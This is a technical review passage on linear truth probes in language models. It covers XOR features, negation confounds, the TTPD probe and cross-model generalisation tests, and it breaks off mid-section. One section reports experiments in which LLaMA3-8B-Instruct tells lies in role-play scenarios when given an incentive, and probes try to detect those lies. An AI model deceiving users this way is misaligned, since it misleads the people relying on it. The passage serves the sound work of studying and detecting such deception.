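In the cancellation argument, association is one of a manageable number of features. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) gives reason to doubt that the number is manageable. The XOR ("exclusive or") of two features is a third feature, present when exactly one of the two is present. Rohin Shah had claimed that language models represent the XOR of features even when the models have no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it.

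Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at layer 14. One probe learned to detect whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice:" and "not" (the XOR of the two), although this feature has no apparent use to the model. In every case he tried, a linear probe classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly. A reader who tried something similar on a different model, with reviews instead of city statements, reached at most 75% accuracy, so the strength of the effect may vary across models and datasets.

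This is another way to describe the problem with affirmative training data. If no training statement contains "not", then truth and "truth XOR not" have the same value for every statement, and a probe will learn a blend of the two. On negated statements they have opposite values, so if both are equally prominent in the activations, they cancel out and the probe is right half the time. For the city statements, "truth XOR not" is the same as association.

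Training on both affirmative and negated statements breaks the link between truth and its XOR with negation. But the training data also hold many other properties constant, such as being about geography, and each could form an XOR with truth that a probe would pick up. Marks doubts that anyone could collect data varied enough to rule out all of them. In his own results, though, probes trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, and transfer was noticeably worse only from affirmative to negated statements. Most combinations are probably too faint to matter. Negation is an exception, perhaps because combining "not" with other features helps a model predict text.

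Here too, if models routinely combine association with "not", a mixed probe could classify both city sets without the model having any general representation of truth. That wouldn't explain the transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary, which is why the comparisons matter so much.

### Truth and probable text

A statement's probability can also correlate with its truth. This correlation changes sign too, from 0.85 for the city statements to −0.63 for their negations, so training on both should make a probe less likely to rely on either probability or association. For probability, the effect may be incomplete because the two correlations aren't equally strong.

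Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training probes directly on probability. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The texts resemble web text, such as market-report blurbs and programming questions, and make no systematic factual claims, so a probe trained to tell the likely endings from the unlikely ones has no opportunity to learn about truth.

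Such probes accurately classified the Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Overall, they transferred worse than probes trained on true and false statements, so the models' activations must contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

The control is imperfect because the likelihood of one final token in rambling text differs somewhat from the probability of a whole sentence about a city. The number comparisons partly address this problem. Truth and probability are roughly uncorrelated in both comparison sets, so tracking probability would barely help a probe trained on them, yet such a probe still works on the translations. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that neither the control nor the comparisons separate truth from common belief.

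### Changing the model's answers

To find out whether the models use the information that the probes read, Marks and Tegmark altered activations along each probe's direction and watched the answers. They showed the 13B and 70B models two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third without a label, and recorded

D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE),

the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE. Then they added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, in a small group of places that earlier experiments had shown to matter, and subtracted it for true statements. They scaled the direction so that, by the probe's own scoring, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the mass-mean probe this is simply μ⁺ − μ⁻.

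Their measure, the normalised indirect effect, compares the resulting change with the ordinary gap between true and false statements. For false statements it is

(D*_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where the star marks the average after the intervention. If D averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, an intervention that raises the false ones to 0.1 closes half the gap and has an effect of 0.5. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The measure for true statements swaps the two groups.

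| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities + negated cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities + negated cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
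| Larger than | mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger + smaller than | logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger + smaller than | mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, mass-mean directions had far larger effects than logistic regression directions, although the probes classified the translations about equally well. This may be because, as in the toy example above, weights chosen to separate true statements from false ones needn't point in the direction in which truth changes the activations.

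Mixing statements with their opposites strengthened the effects for cities in the 13B model, as the cancellation argument predicts. For false statements, the mass-mean effect rose from 0.77 to 0.85, and the logistic regression effect rose from 0.13 to 0.33. For numbers, the mass-mean effect fell from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the mixed probe classified the translations better than the probe trained on "larger than" alone. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it. The 70B model showed no comparable drop.

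The length of the vector may explain part of the puzzle. Classification depends only on which side of zero a score falls, so a short vector can classify well and still barely move an activation. In LLaMA-13B the two comparison directions were nearly opposite, and if the same is true of LLaMA-2-13B, averaging them would produce a short vector.

That can't be the whole answer, because the direction from "larger than" alone contains the same truth component. In the earlier notation, that direction is t + f and the mixture gives t. If the effects of t and f simply added up, f would account for well over half of the original 0.71. But f reverses its relation to truth between the two comparison sets. It is something like "the first number is the bigger one", and there is no obvious reason why adding it should make a model accept a false Spanish translation.

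The results for likely text point to a weakness in the test. Directions from probes trained on likely text, without true/false labels, had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.71 for "larger than" and well above the 0.26 for the mixture. Marks and Tegmark think the cause may be the strong correlation between truth and probability among the translations. If so, a large effect on those statements isn't specific to truth.

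Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked five models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then searched for up to five mutually perpendicular directions that would turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, random combinations of all five flipped every correct answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with one direction to 27% with five. Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger models represent truth in several dimensions. But they optimised the directions to change the answers, so they may instead have found several ways to make a model say "No". A direction's strong effect on answers therefore does not show that it is the only truth direction, or that it represents truth at all.

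Marks and Tegmark measured every effect on affirmative translations, in which the true statements also pair associated words and are more probable. Their 354 negated translations would have made a more discriminating test. Adding a truth direction to a false negated translation should push the answer towards TRUE, whereas adding an association direction should push it towards FALSE.

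## Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler: one direction for truth and one for polarity

Bürger and colleagues expressed an idea close to Marks and Tegmark's cancellation argument as an equation and fitted it to activations from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The equation has one vector for truth and another whose sign depends on polarity. If the equation holds, the lengths of the two vectors determine whether a probe trained on affirmative statements classifies negated ones correctly, does no better than chance, or gets them backwards.

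They also used the truth vector to build a new probe, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). On unseen topics, it did about as well as logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. It did better than logistic regression on less familiar material, especially lies the model generated in role-play.

### An activation in three parts

Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation a of a statement from dataset i as

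a ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μᵢ is the average activation of the dataset. Each dataset has a single topic and a single polarity, such as negated statements about cities, so μᵢ accounts for both the topic and the presence of "not". The other two terms describe only how true statements differ from false ones.

The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements. Among negated statements, the false ones lie further along t_P than the true ones. A true affirmative statement therefore sits at t_G + t_P from its dataset's average, and a true negated statement at t_G − t_P. False statements of each polarity sit the same distance from the average in the opposite direction.

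The product τ·p has a simple meaning: it is the truth value of the claim with "not" removed.

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 exactly when the city and country belong together. So for these statements, t_P has the same role as the association vector in Marks and Tegmark's cancellation argument.

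Bürger and colleagues find t_G and t_P by least squares, choosing the two vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the real activations and their approximations. This problem has an exact solution, so they don't need to fit the vectors iteratively. They use equal numbers of statements from each dataset because otherwise the 1,496 statements about cities would far outweigh the 164 about animals.

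With balanced data, the solution is easy to write down (the formula follows from the equation and isn't in the paper). Let d_A be half the average difference between true and false affirmative statements, and d_N the same for negated statements. Then

t_G = ½(d_A + d_N) and t_P = ½(d_A − d_N).

So t_G points the same way as the mass-mean direction of the mixed data. The fit alone doesn't show that the model has a general truth direction. Any two vectors have a sum and a difference, so the method would produce a t_G and a t_P even in a model with two unrelated truth features, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones.

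### When a probe trained on affirmative statements fails

A linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements finds a direction that Bürger and colleagues call the affirmative truth direction, t_A. They say it fails on negated statements because it combines t_G and t_P. The derivation below, which is not in the paper, uses the equation to explain this failure more exactly for a mean-difference probe.

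Among affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe points along t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their scores is therefore

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The cross terms cancel, so the result holds for any angle between the two vectors. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the lengths are equal, it does not separate them, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones.

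For a worked example, take t_G = (2, 0) and let t_P grow.

| t_P | Probe direction | Affirmative scores (true, false) | Negated scores (true, false) | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 5, −5 | 3, −3 | correct |
| (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 8, −8 | 0, 0 | chance |
| (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 13, −13 | −5, 5 | inverted |

The probe that inverts on negated statements has the widest gap between true and false affirmative statements. A researcher who tested only on affirmative statements would miss the inversion and might even prefer this probe.

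Real activations also vary for reasons unrelated to truth, so AUROC falls gradually from 1 to 0 as t_P grows, rather than all at once. Logistic regression weights may also not follow the mean difference exactly. The rule can still explain results that otherwise look contradictory. For the inversion that Poulis and colleagues found in layers 4 to 10, t_P would have to be longer than t_G in those layers, and for the recovery in the middle layers, t_G would have to become longer than t_P.

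The same arithmetic covers mixed training data. Suppose a share q of the training statements is affirmative, the rest are negated, and half of each group is true. The mean difference is then

2q(t_G + t_P) + 2(1 − q)(t_G − t_P) = 2[t_G + (2q − 1)t_P].

At q = 1 this is the affirmative direction. At q = ½ the factor 2q − 1 is zero, so an equal mixture removes t_P. At q = 0 the probe points along t_G − t_P, and its score gap on affirmative statements is the same |t_G|² − |t_P|² as before. A probe trained only on negated statements should therefore have the same trouble with affirmative statements that a probe trained only on affirmative statements has with negated ones.

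This gives a rough idea of why Levinstein and Herrmann gained so little from adding negated statements. These made up only about 3% of the training data, so q was about 0.97, and a mean-difference probe trained on that mixture would have kept 2q − 1, or about 94%, of its t_P component. Their classifier was a neural network, so this figure doesn't transfer to it directly.

An unequal mixture can also help. In the last row of the table, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to 4 − 9(2q − 1), which is positive when q is below 13/18, so about 28% negated statements would be enough to end the inversion. An equal mixture is still the natural target, because any t_P left in the probe helps with one polarity and hurts with the other.

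### Measuring the two directions

Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. They paired every statement with a negated version and also assembled conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations for each topic. They took activations from layer 12.

t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. To check that this didn't depend on familiar subject matter, they fitted the two directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The AUROC of t_G stayed close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For t_P it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

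The directions therefore carry over between topics, though a model with a separate truth feature for each polarity could produce the same result.

Next, Bürger and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to describe the difference between true and false. They subtracted each dataset's average activation to remove topic and sentence structure, then averaged the true and false statements separately to remove most of the variation unrelated to truth. They ran principal component analysis on the resulting points, two per dataset.

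When Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used only affirmative statements, the first principal component explained about 60% of the variance and the others far less. After they added negated statements, the first two components together explained more than 60%. These two components were almost parallel to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction). When they added conjunctions, disjunctions and German statements, no third component stood out.

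The same two components explain only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, and even in the averaged data, up to 40% of the variance lies outside their plane. Principal component analysis also favours directions along which the points are far apart. An extra direction that separated true from false compound statements by only a small distance could therefore matter for those statements but hardly show in the analysis.

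Bürger and colleagues looked for such a direction in two transfer experiments. In both, they set p to zero for every statement, so that the equation had a single truth vector, and added one logical form at a time to the training data. A direction learned from affirmative city statements worked on affirmative scientific facts but not on negated statements. After they added negated statements, the direction worked on those too, and it better separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions, although the training data still contained neither. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions helped only marginally more.

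They then subtracted each training activation's components along t_G and t_P and trained again on what was left. True and false city statements were still separable, so the model must have features that correlate with truth for cities in particular, which is another reason to balance training data across topics. These leftover features didn't generalize to other topics when the training data contained only affirmative and negated city statements. When they added conjunctions to the training data, the new direction did generalize to conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics.

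So something outside the plane separates true compounds from false ones. It may be a further part of how the model represents truth, or it may be another confound, since every claim inside these compounds is affirmative. Bürger and colleagues give it little weight because the direction learned from affirmative and negated statements already separates compounds well without it. That is a good practical argument, but it doesn't show that the plane is complete. In the revised version of their paper, they claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. They warn that a wider variety of statements might reveal more dimensions, perhaps different ones in different models.

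The plane appeared in all five other models they examined: LLaMA2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. They therefore call it universal, and see it as support for the hypothesis that the representations of advanced models are converging. In each model they used the layer with the widest separation, or one close to it. Poulis and colleagues later found that the results depend on the layer.

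### What the number comparisons add

If affirmative and negated statements had separate truth features, those two features would describe the plane more naturally than t_G and t_P. A probe could first classify a statement's polarity and then apply the matching direction. Bürger and colleagues considered this description but rejected it because of Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven".

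True and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. On the two-feature account they should separate along both, because they are affirmative sentences and should use the affirmative feature, t_G + t_P. This result is probably the best evidence in the paper that t_G is more than an average of the two features. TTPD, trained without any comparisons, correctly classified 98% of the "larger than" statements and 99% of the "smaller than" statements. Logistic regression averaged 90% and 92%, with standard deviations of 15 and 11 points across training runs.

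Bürger and colleagues infer that the model doesn't always treat a statement internally as either affirmative or negated. The association account is a simpler explanation. In a true statement about a city, the two names belong together, but the two numbers in a true comparison are no more closely associated than those in a false one, since both comparison sets contain every ordered pair of numbers. So if t_P encodes association, it should not distinguish true comparisons from false ones.

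This also counts against reading t_P as the truth value of the claim without "not", even though τ·p equals that truth value in the equation. Comparisons have such a truth value too, so t_P should then have separated the true ones from the false. Text probability remains a possible explanation, because Marks and Tegmark found it roughly uncorrelated with truth in both comparison sets. This evidence comes from two closely related sets of sentences, so it would be worth repeating the test with other statements whose truth doesn't depend on which words go together.

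### How TTPD works

TTPD turns the equation into a classifier. Training takes equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and has four steps:

1. Fit the equation by least squares and keep t_G.
2. Use logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. The result is a polarity direction, u, which points from negated to affirmative.
3. Project every activation onto t_G and u, which reduces its 4,096 numbers to two.
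4. Fit a logistic regression classifier to those two numbers, with the true/false labels as the target.

A new statement with activation a then gets the score

σ(α(a · t_G) + β(a · u) + b),

where step 4 supplies the numbers α, β and b.

The polarity direction u separates statements with "not" from statements without it, whether they are true or false. It is easy to confuse with t_P, which separates true statements from false ones. TTPD needs u because affirmative and negated statements lie at slightly different places along t_G, so one dividing line can't fit both. The term β(a · u) moves the line according to polarity.

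TTPD discards the information in t_P. To use it, a classifier would have to reverse the sign of t_P on negated statements, which a linear probe can't do. Bürger and colleagues expect that a classifier using both directions would be much more accurate on Gemma-7B, and they suggest a non-linear one. Such a classifier would have to judge polarity reliably, which could be hard for statements that the model treats as neither affirmative nor negated.

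TTPD differs from ordinary logistic regression mainly in the order in which it learns its parts. It fixes the direction first and then looks for a dividing line, whereas logistic regression chooses both together from all 4,096 numbers. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a direction learned on its own generalises better, but that a good dividing line is then harder to find.

Their error analysis fits this. TTPD's mistakes often came from a misplaced line, but on statements about inventors the direction itself didn't separate true from false well. One misclassified statement is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", which the dataset labels true. Sundback was born in Sweden but did live in the United States, so wrong labels may explain some of the errors on this topic.

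### Scores on topics and statement forms outside the training data

Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and CCS. They gave the mass-mean probe a learned dividing line to make the comparison fair. The table shows each method's accuracy as a percentage, with standard deviations over repeated training runs.

| Probe | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
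| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Mass-mean | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

TTPD has no advantage over logistic regression on unseen topics. Both were trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, which seems to be what matters for this test. Anyone who only needs to classify simple statements on new topics could use logistic regression with balanced data.

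The mass-mean probe's direction is the same as t_G when the data are perfectly balanced, so most of the 1.7-point difference between the mass-mean probe and TTPD presumably comes from TTPD's adjustable dividing line.

CCS did worst but still scored far above the 50% to 57% that Levinstein and Herrmann reported for it. Like them, Bürger and colleagues trained it on statements paired with their negations, but they used a newer model and a middle layer instead of a late one. The improvement adds to the suspicion that the late layers were partly responsible for Levinstein and Herrmann's low scores. CCS's scores varied widely between runs, which suggests that it still sometimes found directions other than truth.

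Compound statements were harder to classify. In the first version of Bürger and colleagues' paper, posted in July 2024, TTPD averaged 75.1% accuracy on conjunctions and disjunctions, logistic regression 70.2% and CCS 69.7%. That version of TTPD also multiplied a statement's position along t_G by the square root of its number of tokens, because true and false statements lie closer together along t_G in longer sentences. The October 2024 revision dropped this step, and TTPD still did better than logistic regression and CCS on compound statements.

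A probe that used only the last claim in each compound would be right 75% to 79% of the time, so an average of 75% can't show that TTPD detected the truth of the whole statement. The scores may also understate how well t_G ranks compounds, because a threshold learned from short, simple statements could easily be in the wrong place for long ones.

Long and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 with newer models. They trained TTPD and logistic regression on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on fourteen other datasets of conjunctions, disjunctions and general facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than for simple statements. They took this delay as a sign that handling "and" and "or" takes a little more processing. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of TTPD levelled off from layer 21 onwards, while that of logistic regression fluctuated from layer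 to layer.

The German results are the more convincing evidence of generalisation. Bürger and colleagues machine-translated the first 50 statements in each affirmative dataset, along with their negations, and Bürger, a native speaker, checked the translations. TTPD's accuracy was only a few percentage points lower than in English. Some of the German negations don't use the direct equivalent of "not". For example, "Feuer braucht keinen Sauerstoff zum Brennen" (fire doesn't need oxygen to burn) negates the noun with "keinen", meaning "no". A direction tied to the English word "not" would have worked less well on such sentences.

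### Lies in role-play

Bürger and colleagues wanted to detect lies, which requires more than classifying sentences written by a researcher. They gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 26 role-play scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent whose property has a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about insects. They sampled 208 replies and sorted them by hand into lies, truthful replies and unclear cases. On the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, TTPD was 93.8% accurate and logistic regression was 79% accurate.

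Here, TTPD caught 91% of the lies, while logistic regression caught 57%. The difference came from the directions they used. Lies and truthful replies separated almost perfectly along t_G, with an AUROC of about 1.00, compared with about 0.86 along the logistic regression direction.

A probe might classify these replies correctly by detecting the incentive to lie, since the model mostly lied when it had one and was honest when it didn't. To check this, Bürger and colleagues tested TTPD on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie. It classified 82% of them correctly, but they note that there were only six such replies.

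Later work suggests that the result doesn't extend to all lie detection. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on true and false statements carried over well to short conversations ending in a lie, but very poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing sentence that prompted the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved the results considerably. Researchers at Anthropic instead fine-tuned models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lies but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones.

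### Whether t_G is itself a mixture

The affirmative truth direction is the sum t_G + t_P, but it looked like a truth direction until researchers tested it on negated statements. Perhaps t_G is also a sum, and some other change in the statements would split it.

In the terms of Marks's post, t_P represents the XOR of "true" and "negated". A reader of an online summary of the paper asked whether t_G might likewise contain the XOR of "true" and "in French", or a feature for being both true and at the end of a sentence. If so, a probe based on t_G could fail on French text or in the middle of a sentence.

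Marks's experiments support the worry to some extent, because balancing the training data for negation deals with only one of the properties that could form an XOR with truth. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* counts about 2^N possible XOR combinations of N basic features, which is far too many to balance.

How much damage this does depends on the lengths of the vectors, just as it did for t_P. Suppose t_G is the sum of a core truth vector c and several perpendicular vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, one for the XOR of truth with each property that never varied in training. (This extends the earlier derivation and ignores XORs of three or more features.) If a test statement differs from the training data in property k, the sign of x_k flips. The gap between true and false statements along t_G shrinks from 2|t_G|² to

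2(|t_G|² − 2|x_k|²).

A single change can therefore make the probe invert only if x_k accounts for more than half of the squared length of t_G. If x_k accounts for 10%, the change shrinks the gap by 20%, and five such changes together are needed to close it. This matches what researchers usually see, which is that probes tend to get gradually worse as the test data move away from the training data and rarely fail all at once. Marks at first found this pattern hard to reconcile with the XOR results.

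Marks's data suggest that XOR vectors are often short. In LLaMA-2-13B, the presence of "not" showed up along the first principal component of the activations and the name "Alice" along the third, but their XOR showed up only from about the sixth. Still, probes don't seem to find XORs merely because the activations have thousands of dimensions. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "not" and "Alice" but could no longer detect the XOR better than a simple "or" of the two would.

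There is no agreed explanation for why a trained model holds these features. The discussion under the post includes two suggestions, which could both be right. One is interference, where a model may compute one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present, and a probe can pick up that difference. The other is that some XORs are useful. To predict text after a negated claim, for example, a model has to reverse the claim's truth value, which is what an XOR with "not" does.

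The reply to the reader conceded that nobody can exclude a mixture without testing every possible change in the data. It added that t_G is learned from short statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, yet works on new topics, new statement types, role-play and replies that end in an exclamation mark. In the formula, each of these tests limits one or more of the x vectors. The German results do the same for language, which answers much of the worry about French. None of the tests can show that t_G is elementary, and the reply expressed doubt that elementary features exist.

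Another kind of mixture would stay hidden even with more variety in grammar or language. The equation assigns a feature to t_P if adding "not" leaves it unchanged, and to t_G if it reverses along with truth. Association is unchanged by "not", so balanced training removes it. Common belief reverses, because people who accept a claim reject its negation, so it ends up in t_G together with truth however many negated statements the training data contain. Bürger returned to this problem in a 2026 study of confounds that training on negated statements doesn't remove.

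## Bao and colleagues: from simple statements to compound statements and questions

Bao and colleagues attribute the failure on negated statements to the language model, whereas Bürger and colleagues attributed it to the probe's training data. Bao and colleagues claim that whether a probe generalizes from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe, and that only more capable models represent truth the same way for both. If they are right, Levinstein and Herrmann's result mainly reflects the model they tested, LLaMA 30B.

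Bao and colleagues tested this claim on eight models. They then trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together and tested the probes on compound statements and on questions with answers.

### One test on eight models

Bao and colleagues used the base and assistant versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained probes on the affirmative statements in each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested the probes on the negations of those statements. This kept the facts the same and changed only the form.

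They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, the mass-mean probe, a linear support vector machine (SVM), and a neural network similar to Azaria and Mitchell's. The SVM finds the dividing plane that leaves the widest margin between true and false statements. A probe passed on a topic if its AUROC, averaged over three runs, was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
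| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four kinds of probe hardly differed. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has already converted negated statements into a form that lets even a simple classifier separate the true ones from the false.

Llama-2-13B and the smaller but newer Llama-3.1-8B passed on the same number of topics, so size can't be the whole explanation. Bao and colleagues refer instead to general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks. But the models also differ in training data and tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

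Their control test with random weights supports a narrower point, that the probes don't create a truth direction by themselves. The highest AUROC in that test, 0.58 for the mass-mean probe, could easily arise by chance with only about 49 test statements. But the control didn't test negation, because it used only affirmative statements about animals. It also can't show whether the probes detect truth or just which animals and classes go together, since a trained model represents both and a random model represents neither.

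### What an AUROC above 0.5 shows

In their text, Bao and colleagues summarise the negation test by the number of topics passed. This count would not distinguish a nearly useless probe, with an AUROC of 0.51, from a nearly perfect one, with an AUROC of 0.99.

Random scores land above 0.5 about half the time. If the six topics were independent, four or more would exceed 0.5 by chance in 34% of cases, so a count of four is weak evidence unless the individual values are well above 0.5. All six would do so in only 1.6% of cases, which makes the result for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more convincing. A count of zero is equally unlikely by chance, so the probes for Llama-2-7B probably tended to rank false negated statements above true ones rather than ranking them at random.

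A minimum AUROC that allowed for chance would depend on the size of the test set. For the 164 negated statements about animals, the AUROC would have to exceed about 0.57 before chance became an unlikely explanation (at the usual 5% level). For the 1,496 negated statements about cities, it would have to exceed roughly 0.52.

But a probe could clear that bar too without showing that affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction. For a mean-difference probe, the AUROC on negated statements rises above 0.5 as soon as the angle between the two truth directions falls below 90 degrees, provided the noise is symmetric. Take Bürger and colleagues' equation with t_G = (1.1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1). The truth direction for affirmative statements is then (1.1, 1) and the one for negated statements is (1.1, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is

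(1.21 − 1) / (1.21 + 1) ≈ 0.095,

which is an angle of about 85 degrees. This model would pass, yet its two directions have almost nothing in common.

A better comparison would be with a probe trained on negated statements. If that probe reached 0.99 and the one trained on affirmative statements reached 0.97, t_P would have to be fairly small. If the probe trained on affirmative statements reached only 0.60, it would be missing a good deal of the model's information about negated statements.

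Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their comparison for two reasons. First, they expect the affirmative and general truth directions to coincide in capable models, which would make TTPD's separate treatment of polarity unnecessary. Passing at 0.5 doesn't establish that the directions coincide. Second, TTPD's scores on one question-answering set were distributed much like those of the mass-mean probe. The equation predicts this similarity when the training data are balanced, because both probes then use nearly the same direction.

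### Conjunctions and disjunctions

For compound statements, Bao and colleagues trained the probes on all the atomic statements, affirmative and negated, and focused on Llama-3.1-8B. The training data contained no "and" or "or" statements but did cover the facts that the compounds combine. To score a compound correctly, a model has to evaluate both claims, interpret the connecting word and compute the combined truth value.

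Bürger and colleagues' disjunctions used a pronoun for the second subject ("or that it is in Japan"), while their conjunctions named both subjects in full. Bao and colleagues also restored the full name in the disjunctions, so that this difference couldn't affect the comparison.

All four probes scored above 0.5 on both forms. They did noticeably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animals, chemical elements and Spanish translations. Among the other models, results were again better for those with greater general capability.

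The 0.5 bar is much too low here, because a probe that uses only the last claim would reach 0.79 on conjunctions.

Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for Llama-3.1-8B to interpret. Long and colleagues' test of the instruct version supports this, since its answers about disjunctions were little better than chance when it was asked directly. The way the statements are built could also produce a gap. The table shows the AUROC that three imaginary probes would get under the sampling rules; these values aren't in the paper. The disjunction column leaves out the scientific facts, whose disjunctions follow a different rule.

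| What the probe tracks | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the last claim is true | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Whether the statement contains no false claim | 1 | 0.5 |
| How many of the claims are true | 1 | 1 |

The middle row matters most. A true conjunction contains no false claims, but each of these disjunctions contains at least one, even when the disjunction is true. A probe that responded to any false claim in a sentence would therefore classify conjunctions perfectly but be unable to tell true disjunctions from false ones.

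Even a probe that only counted true claims would do better on conjunctions than on disjunctions if its scores were noisy. A true disjunction has one more true claim than a false one. A true conjunction has one more than 83% of false conjunctions and two more than the other 17%, and the larger difference makes that 17% easier to distinguish from true ones. So better scores on conjunctions don't by themselves show that the model handles "or" poorly. But these explanations should apply to five of the six topics, and the gap stood out in only three, so the model's knowledge of each topic probably also plays a part.

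### Questions with answers

Bao and colleagues next gave the model questions together with answers and tested whether probes trained only on atomic statements could tell right answers from wrong ones. They saved the activation over the last token of the answer.

One test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Bao and colleagues drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in total, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. The prompt contains the question, four lettered options and a final line such as "Answer: B". The last token is just a letter, so its activation can help a probe only if the model has connected that letter with the question and the option it stands for.

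The other test used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with short answers. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B generate 20 answers to each question and labelled each answer as right or wrong. The wrong answers were therefore the model's own rather than written by the researchers, which is closer to how someone might use a probe.

They report that the probes generalized to both sets, and that they generally separated right from wrong answers better when the prompt contained solved examples. On MMLU they also trained probes on 70% of the question-answer pairs and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had lower AUROCs than the ones trained on atomic statements, which is surprising, since training on the same kind of data as the test usually helps. One possible reason is that Llama-3.1-8B can't answer many of the MMLU questions correctly, whereas it gets most of the capitals and chemical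 symbols in the atomic statements right. The labels for the questions it can't answer would then correspond to nothing in its activations and add noise to the training.

The 0.5 bar raises a different problem for questions. A model assigns some answers a higher probability than others, and the probable ones are often right, so a detector can score above 0.5 without a truth probe. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also treats values above 0.5 as a sign of some transfer between datasets, but it adds a second chart showing only the gain over a method that uses the model's output scores. In its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one method based on output scores reached 0.79 on TriviaQA. The paper's questions and prompts differ from those of Bao and colleagues, so 0.79 isn't an exact threshold for their probes.

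### Calibration and filtering answers

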